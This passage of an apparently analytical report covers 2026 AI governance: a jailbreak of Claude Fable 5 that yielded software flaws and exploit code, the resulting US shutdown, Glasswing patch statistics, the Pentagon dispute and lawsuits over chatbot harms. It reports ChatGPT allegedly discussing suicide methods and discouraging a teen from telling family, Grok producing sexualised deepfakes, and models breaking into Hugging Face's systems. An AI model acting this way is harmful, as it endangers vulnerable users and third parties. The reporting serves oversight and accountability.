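Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws, which led the US government to restrict both models on 12 June. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, which suggests that the classifier added little safety. The restrictions gave Anthropic good reason to play the incident down, but other people could check its claim by giving the weaker models the same task.

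The same incident showed that Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. It has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people could discover it. Anthropic promises to begin introducing countermeasures for the worst cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. This promise is closer to a rule for stopping than anything OpenAI had in 2019, although it doesn't commit Anthropic to withdrawing a model.

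Anthropic keeps traffic from the models in both tiers for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*.

Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had picked, and most defenders are not large companies with an invitation. Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply to use its models without some of the usual restrictions. In October 2026 it merged this programme and Glasswing into three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI had started a similar programme in February, Trusted Access for Cyber, which let both individuals and companies verify their identity and get fewer refusals on security work. This approach reaches small firms and independent researchers more easily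 than Glasswing's invitations did, but checking somebody's identity doesn't establish what they intend to do.

### Government testing before release

The choice of early users can affect who has the best tools and what the developer hears about its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", choose them. If the developer chooses them instead, auditors may worry that they will lose access if they publish something unflattering.

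The US government took a small step in this direction on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days.

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
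2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, check whether they are real and decide which to repair first.

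The scheme adds an observer with skills and secret information that a company lacks, and it gives somebody other than the developer a say in choosing partners. But it has no rule for stopping a release. Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The government would therefore have no power under this scheme to delay a model, even if it found the test results alarming. Testing can last "up to 30 days", so it could be as short as two. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify.

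An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The developer has a commercial reason to want a short period, since it earns little from a model it can't sell. But a long period could also leave other defenders with less time.

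### How much time a stage buys

If open-weight models follow the best hosted ones by 4 to 7 months, as the British government's measurements suggest, a stage of restricted access gives defenders a head start of about that length. For Mythos Preview, the head start would have begun on 7 April 2026 and lasted 122 to 214 days, ending between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3's weights came out 140 days after 7 April.

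Anthropic used the first 63 of those days for Glasswing before it released Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards blocked public access to the most dangerous abilities, so the head start may not have ended with the general release. It ended when people could download a comparable model with removable safeguards.

If government testing delays the first release to other defenders, it uses up part of the same limited time, because open-weight developers keep working during the testing. The following figures assume that the government takes all the time it is allowed and that everyone else has to wait.

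| Government testing period | Time left for others if open-weight models follow in 4 months | In 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 122 days | 214 days |
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | 108 days | 200 days |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | 92 days | 184 days |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 32 days | 124 days |

The government would presumably spend some of its period protecting its own systems, so that time wouldn't be wasted. Restricting a model may also slow competitors who would otherwise train on its answers, which would make the head start longer than these figures indicate. GLM-5.3 still arrived near the short end of the range, but we can't tell from one model how much earlier or later it would have arrived if Mythos Preview had been public from the start.

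Repairing software takes up much of this time. By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days so that the software's maintainers can write a patch. If the patch comes sooner, the finder usually waits about another 45 days for users to install it. When GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August, the 90 days had passed only for flaws reported by 27 May, in the first seven weeks of Glasswing. Even if every maintainer met the deadline, flaws reported later could still have been unpatched.

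### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes counts of the flaws found and what happened to them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

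Most of the confirmed flaws remained unpatched. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severity levels, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

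Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average could only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so flaws that would take three months were not yet counted.

Patching had improved only a little when GLM-5.3 appeared. On 26 August, the day after its weights came out, Anthropic's dashboard listed 4,576 confirmed flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the dashboard listed 421 patches in early September, while Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about 9% of the confirmed flaws. By then, anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in tests of attacks.

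Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws, called the results a "staggering failure" in a later assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, the ledger showed 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. Only 15 of those fixes had come since early September, while findings had risen by almost 12,000.

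However, most of the 37,966 findings are possible flaws that nobody has checked. In *Glasswing*, a German analysis, Cornelißen (2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. The share of flaws that maintainers have fixed varies greatly with what one counts. The following figures combine numbers from VulnCheck, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and a later tally in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

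| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 217, from the ledger | 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% |
| 217, from the ledger | 6,009 confirmed flaws | 3.6% |
| 217, from the ledger | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629, from the later tally | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

None of the four figures is high. The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers responded, if the higher count of patches is right. The second row is closer to what matters for security, because an attacker can exploit an unrepaired flaw whether Anthropic or a volunteer is responsible for the delay.

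Both the counts and the severity ratings are uncertain. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of flaws that outside reviewers had examined rose by 1,368, but the number they had confirmed rose by 1,433. Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings, or one of the totals is wrong. According to Garrity, among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

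Judging roughly from the same dates, so little reached the maintainers because reviewers could not keep up. In the autumn, they were examining about 20 possible flaws a day while Anthropic was adding more than 200. On 2 November, 31,590 were still waiting, and reviewing them at that speed would take more than four years even if the models found nothing new. More reviewers would therefore have helped more than a longer head start. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges this shortage and offers free scans to projects that sign up, but their maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves. According to VulnCheck, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being security flaws and confirmed only six, all minor.

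The harm from the unrepaired flaws is less clear. VulnCheck had tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them. Attackers may have little use for most of these flaws, they may not have found the ones that remain private, or some of their attacks may have gone unnoticed.

Defenders who own their software seem to have used the time much better. Mozilla could repair Firefox without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to ordinary customers, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That was many times the number of open-source flaws that volunteers had fixed by then. Cornelißen notes that the public ledger omits flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products, so outsiders can't tell how much of the head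 start they used.

Anthropic plans to shorten the private period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. This would give maintainers a stronger reason to act before an open-weight model catches up. But volunteers who already can't keep up would have a third as long to write a patch before attackers could read the details.

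## What happened when the US government cut off a hosted model

Staged release depends on the developer deciding when to widen access and when to stop. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department took that decision away from Anthropic by barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both three days earlier, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

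### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat a foreigner's use of a controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of such rules against a specific frontier model. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government had apparently never forced a commercial AI product offline before.

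An operator usually knows how a customer pays and roughly where they are, but neither establishes citizenship. Greenberg Traurig warned that the rules could also cover indirect uses, such as when a company's software passes a foreign employee's request to the model. If 100 million of Fable 5's users had been foreign nationals and a citizenship check had wrongly admitted only one in every 1,000 of them, Anthropic would have given 100,000 people access in breach of the order. The order also took effect immediately, which left no time to build a check.

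| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners in Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, while other partners waited |

The government approved more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

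Negotiations, rather than a court or a published test, brought the models back. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. Chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Wingrove and Metz couldn't establish what the company had to do to satisfy him.

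### The disputed report

The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, a concern that came from the Amazon researchers' report. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's first statement called the flaws minor and previously known but didn't mention the exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June.

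Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order took Fable 5 away from everyone because of something people could also do with a model they had already downloaded.

Officials could reasonably have worried about more than that one piece of code, because one gap in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. A short suspension would have given the government time to find out how far the Amazon technique went. But on the first day, Anthropic had published its main finding, that other models could find the same flaws. The government's own testers at CAISI were well placed to check this finding, and it is hard to see why the check should have taken 18 days.

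Restricting access by nationality also fits the stated danger poorly. The order barred a Canadian engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards from using the model, but an American criminal could have used the same technique. By suspending access for everyone, Anthropic went further than the order required and came closer to addressing the danger the government had described.

Anthropic's main technical response was the new filter, but it raised more false alarms. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the shutdown, though this report has CAISI's opinion only in Anthropic's words.

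### A rushed launch or an arbitrary order

Some officials evidently thought Fable 5 shouldn't have been on the market. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

The dates give this view some support. On 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release. The executive order of 2 June then gave agencies 60 days to set up voluntary testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. If it had waited for the testing to be set up and then allowed the full 30 days of government access, it would have released the model around the end of August. Anthropic replies that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. That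 is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, but it didn't rule out smaller gaps like the one Amazon's researchers found.

Others objected to the government's action. The software developer Simon Willison began his post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) with "Well this is nuts". Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law setting out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

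The executive order had ruled out compulsory licences under its provisions, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. Developers could tell from Lutnick's statement that they might need approval, but not what requirements their models would have to meet.

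Anthropic may well have launched too soon, but the complaint about the order is stronger, because a government that suspects a serious flaw can tell the operator about it privately.

Anthropic didn't sign the July letter defending open-weight models, although it had made the same argument for itself when the government shut down Fable 5. Constantin (2026) saw this as inconsistent in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. An important difference is that Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 if its assurances proved wrong, whereas developers of open-weight models can't withdraw theirs.

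### What Anthropic promised

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

1. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
2. It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them. It will also share new safeguards for testing, show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order created.
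3. It will set up teams to work on shared research priorities and give the government computing power for testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises would let someone outside the company examine some of what normally only the operator can see. But Anthropic wrote them itself and gave no figures or deadlines, and it will largely decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to report. The promises also make Anthropic answerable mainly to one government. A hospital in Brazil that relies on Claude doesn't get early access to the safeguards or advance notice of misuse.

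The promises also do not address nationality. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world, and Axios found it unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The government seems to have accepted a better filter and closer cooperation instead of the restriction it originally imposed.

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. It was preparing to go public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again. A company in that position might agree to sensible testing or to things that are bad for its users, and people outside the talks would have trouble telling which it had agreed to.

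### What a recall can reach

The shutdown is the clearest example so far of one advantage of hosting, which is that the operator can withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic disabled a model for all its customers on the day the order arrived, without having to track down copies. If the model had been helping people attack hospitals, that speed could have prevented much harm. No government could have done the same to Kimi K2.7, because people had already downloaded it.

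Withdrawing a hosted model protects people only from abilities that no other available model offers. According to Anthropic's tests, attackers could have got the help in the disputed request from several other models. The recall therefore probably stopped few attackers, although it affected every customer.

Because of the same reach, one department's decision cut off customers worldwide, most of whom had no say in American politics and had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig told affected businesses to search their sales platforms, programming tools and automated workflows for anything that might call Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Some systems adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could have become dependent on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. The firm also advised businesses to check whether their contracts and internal rules allowed them to switch models.

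Fable 5 had been available for only three days when these customers lost access, and they could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. A company that had spent a year building its products around Fable 5 would have had a much harder time. Anthropic set 1 July as the date for restoring the model on its own services but gave no date for customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds.

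The order was meant to reduce the danger of hacking, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. The approved American organisations lost access to it for two weeks, although they may have been able to use the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover. Two weeks is about a ninth of the 122-day head start that defenders would have if open-weight models followed in four months. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners and some American ones.

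### National independence

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission also saw the episode as a reason for Europe to become more independent in technology. Regnier's criticism was fairly mild, perhaps because the Commission didn't dispute the danger.

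Steininger (2026) reports in *EGDF Calls on EU to Take Action* that the European Games Developer Federation no longer considered the United States a reliable digital partner. *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5*, from the pan-European political party Volt Europa, compared the order to American restrictions on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. Volt says companies responded to those restrictions by moving cryptographers and operations to Europe, and that Europe should now try to attract AI talent in the same way. The comparison overlooks that a small team can write encryption software on ordinary computers, whereas training a model like Fable 5 takes enormous numbers of chips, whose export the American government also controls.

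Downloading a Chinese model is a quicker way to become less dependent on Washington. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That comparison makes GLM-5.2 look better than it is, since AISI found it to be months behind at hacking. Still, a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off may be the better choice for many customers. However, Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

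It is hard to tell how much the shutdown changed governments' plans. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a broader shift, with control over AI within a country's borders going from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. Governments may have used the shutdown to justify projects they already wanted. *Fable in Shackles* predicts that some American companies will also host their own models, particularly in security and biology, where a company excluded from trusted access would have worse tools than its competitors. However, running a large model oneself remains expensive.

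### The Pentagon's complaint

The government was already fighting Anthropic over who controls Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Negotiations failed.

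On 27 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government uses this label to exclude companies whose products might expose its systems to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company presented as a contradiction.

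The label worried customers outside the military. NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reports that more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about it. The company estimated that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly several billion, of its 2026 revenue at risk. It gave this estimate while asking a court for urgent help, so it had a reason to estimate high.

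*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
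| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | It was punishing a critic | It had enough evidence of a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that one of her main reasons was that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after designating it, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of planning sabotage.

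The appeals court, however, upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, a point the government made in early September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

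An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the government worried about guardrails that Anthropic might have built into its products without disclosing them, as well as the restrictions Anthropic had announced. At the hearing in May, the judges discussed the related concern that Claude is opaque. Katsas added that testing the current model wouldn't settle the question, because the Pentagon would soon need a "totally different" new one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

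The appeals majority thus treated a vendor's ability to influence its own model as a security risk. The same ability lets an operator refuse a fraudster's request or correct a model that flatters people. But an army that depends on the model in combat has reason to see that ability as giving an outsider some control over its equipment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Another Lawfare article makes a similar argument about the law in the California case. Congress passed that law in 2011, after foreign spies had used a USB drive to infect classified military networks. The article argues that Congress was thinking of secret sabotage, and that a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else.

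Henderson's distinction matters for accountability because, if announcing a restriction can get a company blacklisted, its competitors have a reason to drop their own restrictions or say less about them. But the majority's concern is also real, since a customer can't easily verify that a company has announced all its restrictions.

The Pentagon could avoid much of this problem by obtaining the weights and running the model itself. It could then test one version thoroughly, keep using it, and remove restrictions by fine-tuning. Anthropic would no longer be able to interrupt an operation, or to see or stop the surveillance it had tried to rule out.

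### Two disputes with one company

Both disputes involved Anthropic and the same administration, so they aren't independent evidence of how governments treat AI companies. The Commerce Department might have responded differently to the same jailbreak report about a company on better terms with the White House. The departments also had different complaints. Commerce thought users could get past Anthropic's restrictions too easily, while the Pentagon objected to restrictions it couldn't remove.

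The pressure may have extended further. In late June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government. Although this was a request rather than an order, OpenAI had just seen the effects of a government order.

The June case shows that a government can take a hosted model away from the whole world through a single company, and that courts may be too slow to help. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic filed an emergency motion with the appeals court on 11 March, and the court refused it on 8 April. Those 28 days were longer than the entire June shutdown, which lasted 18. The final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic first went to court. The June case can't show whether the shutdown prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what Fable 5's users would have done with the model during that time.

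## Whether courts and laws make operators answer for harm

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in one evening, but a family seeking compensation for a death has to find a court that will hear the claim, prove what the chatbot did, and collect from a company that may have no money left. The cases so far show that people can sue an identifiable operator, but winning is harder. Courts may therefore be less able to make operators answer for harm than people who prefer a few identifiable operators often assume.

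### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

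Her claims included negligence and strict product liability. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, she would only have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death.

Character.AI replied that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, and that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. Both arguments appear in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, a slide deck on George Mason University's website. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed the product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas in the conversations. Google remained a defendant, partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component.

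The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The ruling still helps other families, but only by showing that such a claim can go forward.

An operator's records are of limited use to a victim if the operator can withhold them. Garcia could quote many of her son's conversations, but she told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see his final messages because the company called them confidential trade secrets.

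On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which pauses most lawsuits against a company while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. If the company raised nothing else and all its creditors ranked equally, they would recover at most 40 cents on the dollar, and lawyers' fees and any future damages would reduce that amount. Other buyers may offer more. On 4 November the court approved rules for bidding, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

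The lawsuits against Character.AI may not have caused its bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed both its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Whatever the cause, a family that sues now has to wait with the other creditors to be paid. This is one argument for large operators, since Google can pay damages that would bankrupt a startup.

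### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the family, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, and offered to help write a note.

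His parents learned of this only by searching his devices after he died, but OpenAI already had the messages. By the family's account, the company's moderation software flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and they scored the last photograph Adam sent at 0% for risk.

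These are one side's allegations, and some passages describe what OpenAI's software could have detected rather than what anyone at the company noticed. But if the figures are right, a rule that applied only to the latest message would have missed the final warning, while the weekly totals had been rising for months, which is the kind of pattern operators are supposed to be good at noticing.

OpenAI relies on the same conversations for its defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A jury would have to decide what Adam would have done without ChatGPT,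 which the stored conversations can't establish.

If Adam had used an open-weight model on his own computer, his parents might have found the same conversations, but they wouldn't have had a company's risk scores or design decisions to point to. The family alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. A court can order OpenAI to hand over the documents behind those decisions.

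The case also had an effect long before any verdict. The week the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for long conversations and for users in crisis (Fortune, 2025).

### Thirty-three lawsuits and nine states

On 3 February 2026 a California judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. Joining cases saves courts from deciding the same question repeatedly, but a family that was ready early has to wait for the rest.

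By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Fifteen months after the Raines sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The Raines say it is a product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. If OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service, the families lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence.

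In one of the newest cases, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised suicide in conversations with his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Mathias died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI reported large improvements in its answers about suicide. Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and the family went three months without information. Habib could sue in San Francisco because one identifiable company there runs ChatGPT. Suing would have been much harder if Mathias had used an altered model that someone had uploaded anonymously.

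In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts agree, operators won't have to act on conversations just because they can read them, but if courts disagree, operators will have good reason to report many more users to the police, including novelists and people who are merely angry. A duty to warn that applied only when staff had read a conversation would be worse, because it would discourage operators from reading conversations.

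State governments can sue without waiting for the families. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, particularly for children. This charge may let states avoid the hardest question in the Raine case, because they can try to prove that a company misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death.

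The states also cite OpenAI's own disclosures about its models breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. Lawyers are entitled to use such admissions, but doing so gives companies another reason to voluntarily disclose less, which strengthens the case for laws that compel disclosure.

### Grok

In late December 2025, people began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs posted on X. Grok often published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images of people a day, or about 3 million in total, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't check the original photographs or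 the requests, so it couldn't tell how many people had consented.

The usual difficulties in tracking harm hardly applied here, because xAI ran the model and owned X, so it had the requests, the images and the requesters' accounts. Many of the images were also public. X at first emphasised its users' responsibility, warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

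On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the period the campaign group studied, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation. The company could have made the same change in the first few days. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found such deepfakes still hosted on Grok's platform.

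Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case on 14 October, nine months after opening it. Britain's Online Safety Act was part of the problem. Ofcom explained in February that the Act let it investigate X as a social network, but not how Grok's separate app created illegal images. The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January.

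Ofcom has since turned to platforms in general, warning technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

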